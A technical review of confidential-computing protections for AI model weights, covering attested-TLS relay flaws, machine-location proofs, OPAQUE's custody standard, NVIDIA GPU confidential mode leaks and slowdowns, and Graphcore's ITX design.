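When a launch involves a GPU, OPAQUE's standard requires both reports to cover the challenge, the measurement of the running program and the transport key for that specific launch. The host in the example is hypothetical, but Rezabek and colleagues describe the same trick with a CPU and a security chip.

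### A report from one machine, a connection to another

The client's connection must also end at the attested machine. Clients normally connect through TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, which uses a certificate to prove the server's name. Attested TLS adds evidence of what the server is running. In 2026, researchers published two kinds of attack on attested TLS.

The first is diversion, in which an attacker can steer a client's connection to another server with identical measurements. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. The client learns that it has reached a protected machine with the right software, but not whose machine it is.

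The second is relay, where the evidence comes from a genuine server but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's. This flaw is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-33697. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied designs that attest during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. In these designs, the server includes something specific to the session in its report so that the client can match the report to the connection. They modelled seven choices of what to include in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a formal description of a protocol.

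| What the report contains | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce (a random number in its first message) | Meta's AI |
| Client's attestation nonce (a separate challenge) | None listed |
| Early exporter (a value derived from the client's first message) | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
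| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier draft internet standard |

Their test has a simple form. Let ev be a piece of evidence, x the secret of the connection on which the client accepts it, and y the secret of the connection on which the server issued it:

Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

If x and y can differ, the client has accepted evidence from someone else's connection. The researchers ran the test for three secrets: the Diffie-Hellman value that the two sides compute from each other's opening messages, the key for the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's data. All seven choices failed the test for the third secret.

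The key for the client's data depends on a transcript that includes the server's final handshake message. The server sends its evidence before that message and before it has authenticated itself, so the evidence can't refer to the finished transcript.

If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards the client's nonce to a genuine server and passes the resulting report back. The attacker also needs the server's private key if the report contains the matching public key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers this second case and states that the attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel or an attack on the processor's speculative execution. The severity score of 7.5 out of 10 doesn't convey how substantial that condition is.

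The formal CVE entry covers only Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. NVD listed no patch when it published the entry in March. Other products have the same weakness but are not in the entry. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) records that Edgeless Systems issued its own advisory in July, with a score of 7.4. In the same month, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its implementation, and one draft standard was withdrawn by its authors. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also counts Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the systems affected by the CVE. The researchers list Meta's method as vulnerable, but their table of vendor acknowledgements has no entry from Meta.

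Sardar and colleagues want developers to move attestation to after the handshake. Both ends can then derive a value, called an exporter, from the completed connection, and the server includes it in its report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the server, and their exporters don't match. The researchers add that most applications need repeated attestation anyway, so a separate mechanism inside the handshake brings complexity for little gain.

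*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's temporary key share, Y = g^y, into the evidence. The client computes the same hash from the message it received. The share is public, but an attacker who copies it still lacks y and so can't compute the connection's keys. This choice is not one of the seven in the table. Sardar and colleagues object to evidence that involves no shared secret, so they would presumably object to TLSLatch too, although an attacker has to break into a particular session to steal its y, whereas a stolen signing key can be used for several sessions.

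Sakurai disagrees with Sardar and colleagues about how much the flaw matters. He thinks a design that includes the server's certificate in the report fails only if a private key leaks, which on a properly attested machine would take a physical attack. They answer that keys also leak through bugs in code, or because somebody else supplied them to the server. Their assumption seems safer, given how many software attacks on CVMs researchers published in 2026.

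In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, an article from the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) attributes the flaw to one way of binding attestation evidence to a connection, not to the hardware root of trust. He recommends attesting first and provisioning secrets afterwards. The release procedure with a transport key follows this order. A relayed TLS session doesn't expose the weight key, because the broker also encrypts it so that only the attested CVM can decrypt it. If the broker sent the key through an attested TLS connection without this second encryption, an attacker relaying the session would receive it.

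### Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

Even a secure connection to the attested machine doesn't show where that machine is. Intel and AMD don't claim that TDX and SEV-SNP withstand tampering with the memory bus, and Rezabek and colleagues report that the equipment for it costs less than $1,000. An attacker can therefore buy a genuine server, run the approved software on it at home, and pass every check. Two proposals try to establish that the machine belongs to an organisation that guards its servers.

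Proof of Cloud, by Rezabek and colleagues, adds a second root of trust, the TPM. Cloud servers commonly have one, and the cloud provider can issue a certificate for it. A verifier requests the CVM's report and a signed statement from the TPM, and checks that the boot measurements in the two agree.

A naive version of this is open to what the paper calls a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker runs the CVM at home and forwards every TPM request to a real cloud server. To protect rented bare-metal servers, the paper uses Intel's measured-launch feature to record the server's firmware, kernel and virtual-TPM program in the physical TPM. The TPM unlocks the virtual TPM's signing key only if those records match the approved values, so a server with altered software, such as a program that forwards requests to outsiders, can't use the key. Finally, the CVM includes a hash of the matching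 public key in its own CPU report.

The design has a formal proof, but the proof assumes that the cloud provider is honest about physical access. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption on economic grounds, arguing that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose more in reputation than it could gain. They concede that when the provider runs the virtual TPM itself, the result depends on the provider's conduct as well as on hardware. They built the system only for TDX because AMD lacks the runtime registers it needs.

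Sakurai's TEE Anchor relies on CPU identifiers instead of a TPM. Every CPU that supports one of the main confidential-computing systems has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation reports or certificates. An organisation reads the identifier of each server it owns and signs a certificate for it. A verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the organisation's certificate. An attacker can download the organisation's certificate but can't make a different chip's report match it. A stolen attestation key doesn't help either, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

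The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. He contrasts this with roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's statement in Proof of Cloud. Half a second hardly matters for a key release that happens once, before the server loads 60 GB of weights. His stronger objections are that a TPM brings its own vulnerabilities and that a design that needs one is harder to deploy. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies them. TEE Anchor works across Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although the Arm tests used an emulator because production hardware was not available.

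The certificate establishes who owns a server but only implies where it is. If someone carries the server out of the building, its certificate remains valid until the organisation revokes it. Sakurai also leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, so a dishonest technician in the data centre can defeat the scheme, as they could Proof of Cloud. An honest owner doesn't prevent attacks like Fabricked either, because an intruder who controls the host can carry them out remotely. Both proposals help most against an outsider with their own server. They help much less if the model owner mainly fears the cloud provider, because they require more trust in that provider.

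Both also identify a CPU rather than an accelerator, so the model owner still needs proof that the two chips are connected to extend the result to the GPU that holds the weights.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is for developers who must let a model run on a customer's own infrastructure. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer". The developer signs the conditions the customer's machine must meet, and can stop further releases of the key if those conditions change.

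OPAQUE published the standard as a developer preview, with a software kit and a public test suite. The company reports that, in its own tests, it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

The public suite has 91 checks at four levels, with 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They test whether the reference code applies the protocol's rules correctly, using made-up certificate roots, but they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A developer could therefore pass all 91 with code that had never examined a real GPU's certificate chain. The quick-start demonstration is even less like a real deployment because it runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

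This is a reasonable way to test a protocol's logic, because expired, revoked and mismatched certificates are easy to synthesize. Anyone who plans to entrust valuable weights to the standard also needs to test it on the actual hardware. A customer who owns the server has unlimited physical access to it, so this developer has most reason to fear the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. OPAQUE acknowledges the published physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved them.

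## Separating accelerator memory from the host, and the cost in speed

Once a key broker has released the key, a program in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) can decrypt the weights, but they still have to reach the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data that crosses the PCIe link between the CVM and the GPU, and uses access control to keep the host out of the GPU's memory, where the weights are in plaintext. Because the GPU works on plaintext, it computes at almost its normal speed, and most of the slowdown comes from moving data across the link.

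In Gu and colleagues' threat model for this mode, the attacker controls the host and its attached devices, can read and alter traffic on the PCIe link, and can reach the GPU's settings through the motherboard's management controller. But the CVM has to be trustworthy. It holds the weights before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it doesn't need to attack the GPU.

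### A firewall around the GPU's memory

In normal mode, an administrator on the host can read and change a GPU's memory and its control registers, which hold its settings. They do this through base address registers (BARs), which make parts of a PCIe device appear as ordinary memory addresses. Confidential mode puts a firewall in front of these addresses and takes effect only when the GPU next resets.

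The firewall stops the host from reaching the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed this region, the GPU blocks that engine from all memory outside it, and any attempt to access that memory causes a fault. Without this restriction, a GPU program could write the weights into the small unprotected part of memory. Bulk data crosses the boundary through the copy engines, which encrypt whatever they take out. Two of the GPU's small internal processors can also move data across the boundary.

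Some control registers stay open because the host still needs to manage the GPU. To find out how many, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acts as a hostile host and reads the H100's entire 16 MB register space in about 4.2 million reads of 4 bytes each. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, but 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned nonzero values.

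NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 fields matter. According to the driver's source code, one exposed value gives the position of the latest entry in a buffer of memory faults. A zero in the scan could mean that the firewall hid a register or that no register exists at that address. The program only read registers, so its results don't show which ones a host could change. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the remaining fields are for and why the host needs them.

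### Session keys and counters

The driver in the CVM sets up an SPDM session with the GPU System Processor (GSP), the small processor that manages the GPU's resources. They agree on a master secret and derive all their other session keys from it. An H100 has 44 of these keys:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP: commands and replies, memory transfers in each direction, and two kinds of fault report.
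- Six protect what the CVM sends to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. User programs, drivers and the memory-clearing function each have one key for encryption and one for signing.
- The other 32 belong to the copy engines. The H100 has eight logical copy engines, and each has separate keys for the two directions of travel and for two levels of privilege (user programs and drivers), which makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32.

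To stop the host from replaying old messages, each channel keeps a counter for each direction and increments it after every message. In simplified form, the sender computes:

(cᵢ, tᵢ) = Encrypt(K, i, mᵢ)

K is the session key, i the counter, mᵢ the message, cᵢ the encrypted message and tᵢ an authentication tag. Suppose the GPU has received message 7 and its counter is now 8. If the host sends message 7 again, the GPU checks the tag against counter value 8, and the check fails. The counters protect data crossing the link against replay, but they don't protect data already in the GPU's memory.

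### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, because the CPU treats every attached device as untrusted. The two sides therefore exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all reach. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer. A block of the 60 GB example model takes this route:

1. The inference program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, to copy the block to the GPU.
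2. The CUDA driver encrypts the block on the CPU with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces an authentication tag. It uses a copy engine's key for transfers to the GPU and the channel's current counter value.
3. The driver puts the encrypted block and its tag in the staging buffer. The host can copy or corrupt them but can't read the weights.
4. The copy engine fetches the block over PCIe by direct memory access.
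5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext to the compute protected region. If the host has changed a single bit, the check fails.

Results that return to the CVM take the same route in reverse.

Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of this sequence because the CUDA driver is closed source. They intercepted its calls to OpenSSL, an encryption library, and saw it use the copy engines' keys. Asad and Grunseid traced the same library while copying 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a CVM. They counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, the same size as the staging buffer. If copies to the GPU use pieces of this size, the example model would be copied in about 116,000 pieces.

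### Clearing memory

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver prepares commands to overwrite it with zeros and signs them. SEC2 checks the signature before running the commands, so the host can't change which addresses they clear.

The GPU also clears its memory between sessions, which matters because the host can reassign a GPU from one CVM to another. According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), the session keys are lost when the driver shuts down, and the GPU cannot open a new SPDM session until a reset has scrubbed the GPU. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the driver running when no program is using the GPU, so that the next program can start without a reset.

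### What the host can still see and change

NVIDIA says all command buffers and GPU programs are encrypted and signed before they cross PCIe. Gu and colleagues traced six paths between the CVM and an H100 to check how far this is true.

| Path | What it carries | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Message headers, queue positions and the addresses of the queues |
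| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of driver data | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | The position of the latest report |
| Unified virtual memory | Work that manages memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue positions and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Memory clearing | Commands to erase freed memory | The commands and their completion signals |
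| CUDA | Weights, prompts, GPU programs and their arguments | Unknown, because the software is closed source |

The most serious exposure is on the command path to the GSP. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding data in plaintext, including a table with the address of every page in the queues. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can easily find it by checking the start of each 4,096-byte page for a number equal to that page's address. The attacker can then use the table to find the message headers, and can identify the type of command in a longer message "with high accuracy" by counting the message's parts.

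A host could also change the pointers that mark which message comes next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although they don't report carrying out such an attack. The host still couldn't write a new command, because it lacks the key. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

To look for timing leaks, Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the lifetime of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host watching the command queue could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but the timing wouldn't reveal their contents. They suggest making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

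The weaknesses in unified virtual memory are harder to exploit. A host could redirect SEC2 to commands the host wrote, but SEC2 would reject them because they lack a valid signature. The commands that clear memory are also signed, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A host that forged this signal might cause the driver to treat memory as erased when it wasn't. The old data would still be inside the protected region, so the host would need another flaw to read it.

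None of these findings directly exposes weights or prompts, but both travel over the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could examine least. They saw which keys the CUDA driver requested, but they call their account of how it protects each kind of data "reasoned speculation". They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper doesn't include a response from the company. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, so later releases may behave differently.

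### Computation stays fast while transfers slow down

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the slowdown from each part of this mechanism on NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, with a CVM protected by Intel's TDX. Large matrix multiplications ran at 0.998 of normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A test of the GPU's memory reached 0.912 of normal speed, a larger drop than the paper's summary of "parity" suggests.

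Transfers from the CVM to the GPU slowed from 55.48 to 11.26 GB/s, about a fifth of normal speed. At those rates, the example model's 60 GB would take 5.3 seconds to transfer instead of 1.1.

Part of the reason is that the CPU has to encrypt everything in software. On NVIDIA's B200, another Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid found that about one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. One core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and they measured transfers of about 10 GB/s. Using more threads made the transfers slower, and 16 threads reached 5.4 GB/s. In another test they measured 3.5 GB/s in the same direction, and they don't explain the difference.

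Yin and Wang raised the transfer rate from about 5 to 35 GB/s on an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU without NVLink, by using 24 CUDA contexts. A program that uses a GPU normally has one context, which holds its memory and channels. Asad and Grunseid's threads all shared one context, so the two results are compatible. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the maximum number of contexts depends on how many secure copy channels the GPU supports.

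Language models also make many small crossings, for which the fixed cost matters more than the transfer rate. To produce a token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small programs, called kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. This gives a simple estimate:

added time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

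A test of the estimate used a 9-billion-parameter model running in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Each step needed about 185 submissions, so the predicted extra time was 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28.

A server can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can submit them all at once. In an artificial test with 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The delay without a graph works out to about 20 microseconds per kernel. Asad and Grunseid measured 31 microseconds in a group of eight GPUs, and they treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

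A program can normally save time by doing other work during a copy or by running several copies at once. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the CPU thread has to wait for each copy, and copies in the same context run one after another. They estimate a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per crossing, but they inferred this from timings inside the CVM, and 32-byte copies in their own test took only about 40 microseconds each. The higher figure is probably due to software setting up a new buffer for every copy.

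### Why reported losses range from 1% to 39%

NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Its published results for a B300 show throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. The average loss is 3.9%, so 98% is better than its typical result. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), an academic study of the older H100, reports losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. The other two sets of measurements include much larger losses.

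| Source | Hardware and software | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8% |
| NVIDIA | B300, patched SGLang | 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched SGLang | 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | 72-billion-parameter model, ten combinations of input and output length | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
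| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | 229-billion-parameter model, 2,048-token outputs | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | 120-billion-parameter model with a capped request rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Dense models of 27 and 31 billion parameters | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Mixture-of-experts models of 26 and 35 billion parameters | 25–28% |

Much of the difference comes from software. SGLang, another open-source serving program, copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, this copy makes the scheduler wait and leaves the GPU idle. In Asad and Grunseid's test of the 8-billion-parameter model, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. The patch moves the waiting to a separate thread so that the scheduler can continue.

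Their main comparison overstates the patch's effect because the patched test also used a much larger model, which spends longer on each step and so makes a fixed delay less noticeable. In their single-GPU test, however, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal mode. NVIDIA used a similar patch in its own benchmark, so its figures don't apply to a customer who runs unpatched software.

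Yin and Wang traced the loss in vLLM to a similar cause. With a 27-billion-parameter model, almost all the extra time came from 1,138 calls that each set up a small buffer and copied it to the GPU. The average call took 31.7 microseconds in normal mode and 1,389 in confidential mode.

By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it copies out the results of the last one. In normal mode this raised throughput from 4,153 to 4,522 tokens per second, but in confidential mode it lowered throughput from 4,104 to 3,550. With the feature off in both modes, throughput was only about 1% lower in confidential mode. But an operator in normal mode would leave it on, so the fairer comparison is 4,104 against 4,522, a loss of 9%.

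They also wrote a patch that moves the waiting to another thread, as in SGLang. In their tests with 512 simultaneous requests, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. That closes about half of the gap, although they credit the patch with recovering up to 92% of it. The patched throughput is 92% of normal speed.

The slowdown also depends on the workload. Small delays hardly affect the throughput of a service with a capped request rate, because it has time to spare between requests. In Yin and Wang's tests, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, slowed more than dense models. They attribute this to more frequent small transfers between the host and the accelerator. The worst case was a server retrieving KV cache entries it had moved to CPU memory. Its time to first token rose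 from 405 to 935 milliseconds, although turning off vLLM's overlapping brought it down to 413. These delays help explain why some operators keep the cache outside protected hardware, where the host can read it.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further. Asad and Grunseid found that their 229-billion-parameter model lost 14.4% of its throughput when it produced 256 tokens per request but only 1.1% when it produced 2,048. Most of the encrypted traffic that slows the GPUs occurs while they process the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss from about 3% to 1.5%. Encryption slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13% in most of their tests.

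Faster GPUs can increase the percentage loss, because computation takes less time while the crossings take about as long. Yin and Wang report a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300. However, the B300 required a newer version of vLLM, so the GPU may not account for the whole difference.

### Loading a 120-billion-parameter model

Yin and Wang's largest improvement was in the loading time of gpt-oss-120b, the model on which the 60 GB example is based. The default loader took 287 seconds in confidential mode. Using eight threads reduced this to 57 seconds, and a faster loader called fastsafetensors reduced it to 36. They then reduced it to 20 seconds by spreading the transfer over eight CUDA contexts, and to 8.4 seconds by preparing those contexts in advance.

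The reported 34-fold "slowdown" compares 287 seconds with 8.4 seconds, both in confidential mode, so it measures the improvement in software and not how much confidential mode slows loading. The whole file could transfer in under 6 seconds at the ordinary confidential rate of 11.26 GB/s, so most of the 287 seconds must have had another cause. The 8.4 seconds leaves out the time to create the eight contexts, which took 5.2 seconds when the loader didn't prepare them in advance. Even so, the improvement makes it much more practical to start a new server when demand rises or to replace a failed one.

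### How far to trust the measurements

Yin and Wang's main B300 results come from single runs, and they have since returned the hardware. Single runs can mislead. An early test by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state that a reboot fixed. They ran their main eight-GPU test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and found losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. Many of their other figures also come from single runs, which they say can vary by about two percentage points.

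Most of these researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, and the server maker Supermicro lent them the machines. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, are the exception, but they tested an older GPU.

The benchmarks consistently show almost no slowdown in the GPU's own computation. Operators whose services give long answers on well-configured software can reasonably expect a slowdown of a few percent. Those whose services often reload models or move the KV cache need to measure their own slowdown, because an average from steady text generation is a poor guide to it.

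### Direct encrypted access to the CVM's memory

Two PCIe standards could remove the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the hardware at each end of the PCIe link, so the CPU no longer has to do it in software. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a CVM accept a device as trusted and give it direct access to private memory. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

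Gu and colleagues describe how a CVM would accept a GPU. The host first contacts a security manager inside the GPU through SPDM. A trusted component on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements, then passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. The IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory each device can reach, blocks devices the CVM hasn't accepted.

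This would remove the CPU's encryption work and the extra copy through shared memory. It could also close some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because the command queues would no longer need to be in memory the host can read. Asad and Grunseid expect it to allow GPUDirect RDMA, a direct data exchange between a network card and a GPU that confidential mode doesn't currently support. It wouldn't reduce the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

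Direct access also requires the CVM to trust the GPU with more data. A compromised GPU can already read any weights and prompts that the CVM sends it, but with direct access it might also reach private data that the CVM did not send.

The CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let IDE traffic through (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). The software isn't ready either. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the single-GPU confidential modes for Hopper and Blackwell worked through a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues found that driver version 590 still used one. Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned for later releases. Yin and Wang in May, and Asad and Grunseid in June, still described TDISP as not yet shipped for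 systems like theirs.

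## Which components must be trusted: designs that leave the CPU out

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on both a GPU and a CPU, usually from different companies. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the mode requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines (CVMs). The CPU is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is everything the security guarantee depends on.

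For the 60 GB example model, the trusted computing base includes the CPU and GPU, their firmware, and everything that runs in the CVM: a guest operating system, the GPU driver, NVIDIA's CUDA software and the inference program. The CVM holds the weights in plaintext before the GPU does, so breaking the CPU's protection, as the Fabricked attack did on AMD processors, is enough to expose the model.

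Wang and Oswald found that most designs for protecting GPUs rely on the CPU, because the GPU's driver runs there. They say researchers often judge a design by the size of its trusted computing base, since less code usually means fewer flaws. But Wang and Oswald consider it unreasonable to compare designs by size alone. It is more useful to know who makes each component and what a flaw in it would expose.

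### The argument for an accelerator that protects itself

The case for leaving the CPU out has four premises.

1. A flaw in any part of the trusted computing base can break the guarantee.
2. In NVIDIA's design, the CPU's protection is one of those parts, because the CVM holds the weights in plaintext.
3. CPU protections fail fairly often. BadFuse, TEE.fail and Fabricked all defeated them within about a year.
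4. The accelerator doesn't need the CVM. The owners of the weights and the data can encrypt both for the accelerator itself, so that the host only ever carries ciphertext.

If all four are true, an accelerator that enforces its own isolation removes a class of attacks. This improves security overall only if the firmware and hardware added to the accelerator introduce fewer flaws than the change removes.

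The fourth premise is the most doubtful because it depends on the job. A developer can encrypt a training run in advance, since the program and the data are fixed before it starts. A chat service has to accept users' connections, turn their text into tokens and group their requests into batches, and this work normally runs on the CPU. Unless the accelerator does this work instead, the CPU will have access to the prompts, even if it never has access to the weights.

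The change would also be slow. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for protecting AI models from the most capable states, that hardware security features take years to develop. Chip designers have to include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so customers can't request them once the chip exists. Compatibility is another problem, because accelerators already in data centres lack these features and their drivers are written to read and write the device's memory freely.

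### Graphcore's ITX

Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore built the idea into a working chip. Their design, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), is part of Graphcore's GC200 accelerator, which the company calls an Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) reports that the extensions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave its compute cores unchanged.

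The IPU suits this purpose better than a GPU. It has 1,472 units called tiles, each with a core and its own memory, for a total of about 900 MB on the chip. Data in this memory never leaves the chip during computation, so ITX doesn't need to encrypt it. The compiler also decides before the program runs what each tile does and when it exchanges data with the host. On a GPU, the driver makes many of these decisions while the program runs, so the model owner has to trust the driver.

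ITX adds three pieces of hardware:

- The Confidential Compute Unit (CCU) is a root of trust in a separate chip on the board. It creates the protected environment, signs attestation reports and receives the keys.
- A trusted mode blocks the host from the IPU's settings and tile memory. The only way out is a reset that erases both the keys and the memory.
- Four encryption engines sit between the PCIe connection and the tiles. Each handles 16 GB/s in one direction, and together they keep up with the link's full speed of 32 GB/s. In NVIDIA's design, by comparison, a CPU core does the encryption in software.

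In the version that Vaswani and colleagues built, a training job runs like this:

1. The model developer compiles the program on a trusted machine that the host can't reach, and encrypts it. The compiler also produces a manifest, which describes the job. Each data provider encrypts its own data separately.
2. The host, which stores these encrypted files, asks the CCU to start a job. The CCU waits for unfinished transfers, switches the IPU to trusted mode, clears the tile memory and measures the IPU's settings.
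3. The CCU signs a report that covers those settings, the manifest, the certificates of everyone involved and a new public key.
4. The developer and the data providers check the report and send their keys, encrypted so that only the CCU can read them. They can then go offline.
5. The CCU loads the keys into the encryption engines and a small start-up program into the tiles. The tiles fetch the main program and the data from the host in blocks of up to 1 KB, and the engines decrypt each block on its way in.
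6. The IPU encrypts the trained model for the people whom the manifest names as its recipients.

No CPU enclave takes part. The host can delay or stop the job, but it holds no keys.

### How the compiler plans the encrypted transfers

ITX divides each stream of data into frames:

frame = IV || encrypted data || tag

IV = (type of stream, stream number, frame number)

The IV (initialisation vector) is a cipher input that must be different for every frame encrypted with the same key. The tag lets the engine detect any change to the frame. The IV and the tag take up 16 bytes each, or about 3% of a full frame.

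If a tile requests frame 7 and the host returns frame 6, the engine still decrypts it, because frame 6 is genuine and its tag is correct. But the compiler has already written the expected IV into the tile's program, so the tile finds a 6 instead of a 7 and raises a security exception, which the CCU handles. NVIDIA's mode gets similar protection from a counter on each channel, but ITX can also keep a data set encrypted on disk and use it to train several models, because the IVs don't depend on the model or the batch size.

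The compiler is now part of the trusted computing base. If it gave two frames the same IV under one key, the encryption could fail catastrophically, and if it translated the model wrongly, the result would be wrong. The compiler requires less trust than a driver because it runs on the owner's machine before the job starts. Parties that distrust each other can all review the source, compile it themselves and check that they get the same manifest.

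The CCU's identity follows the DICE scheme, but the CCU generates its own device secret the first time it starts, whereas in some designs the factory supplies it. Even the manufacturer therefore never learns the secret. This means Graphcore can't compute the keys that a firmware update will produce, so a permanent key on each card certifies them. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that malicious start-up firmware could misuse this key to pass as another version. Graphcore signs the firmware to defend against this.

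### What the ITX prototype showed

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX by training three sizes of ResNet, an image classifier, on 32-by-32-pixel pictures. They used one IPU on a development board, at a reduced clock speed. The largest version took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. The smallest had an overhead of 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim of less than 5%.

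Almost all of the extra time went into loading settings into the encryption engines, which the prototype's firmware did slowly. Encrypting the data accounted for only 1.3% of the overhead. A fixed delay would hardly matter in a training run that lasts for weeks, so the 3% figure is the better estimate for long jobs. The paper also reports speeds 13 to 17 times those of a 48-core CVM on an AMD server, but that mostly reflects the difference between an accelerator and a CPU.

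The software supported only one IPU and could not yet resume an interrupted job securely. Vaswani and colleagues left attempts to break the hardware for future work. The design also doesn't guarantee the freshness of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, so a host could restart a job from an old one.

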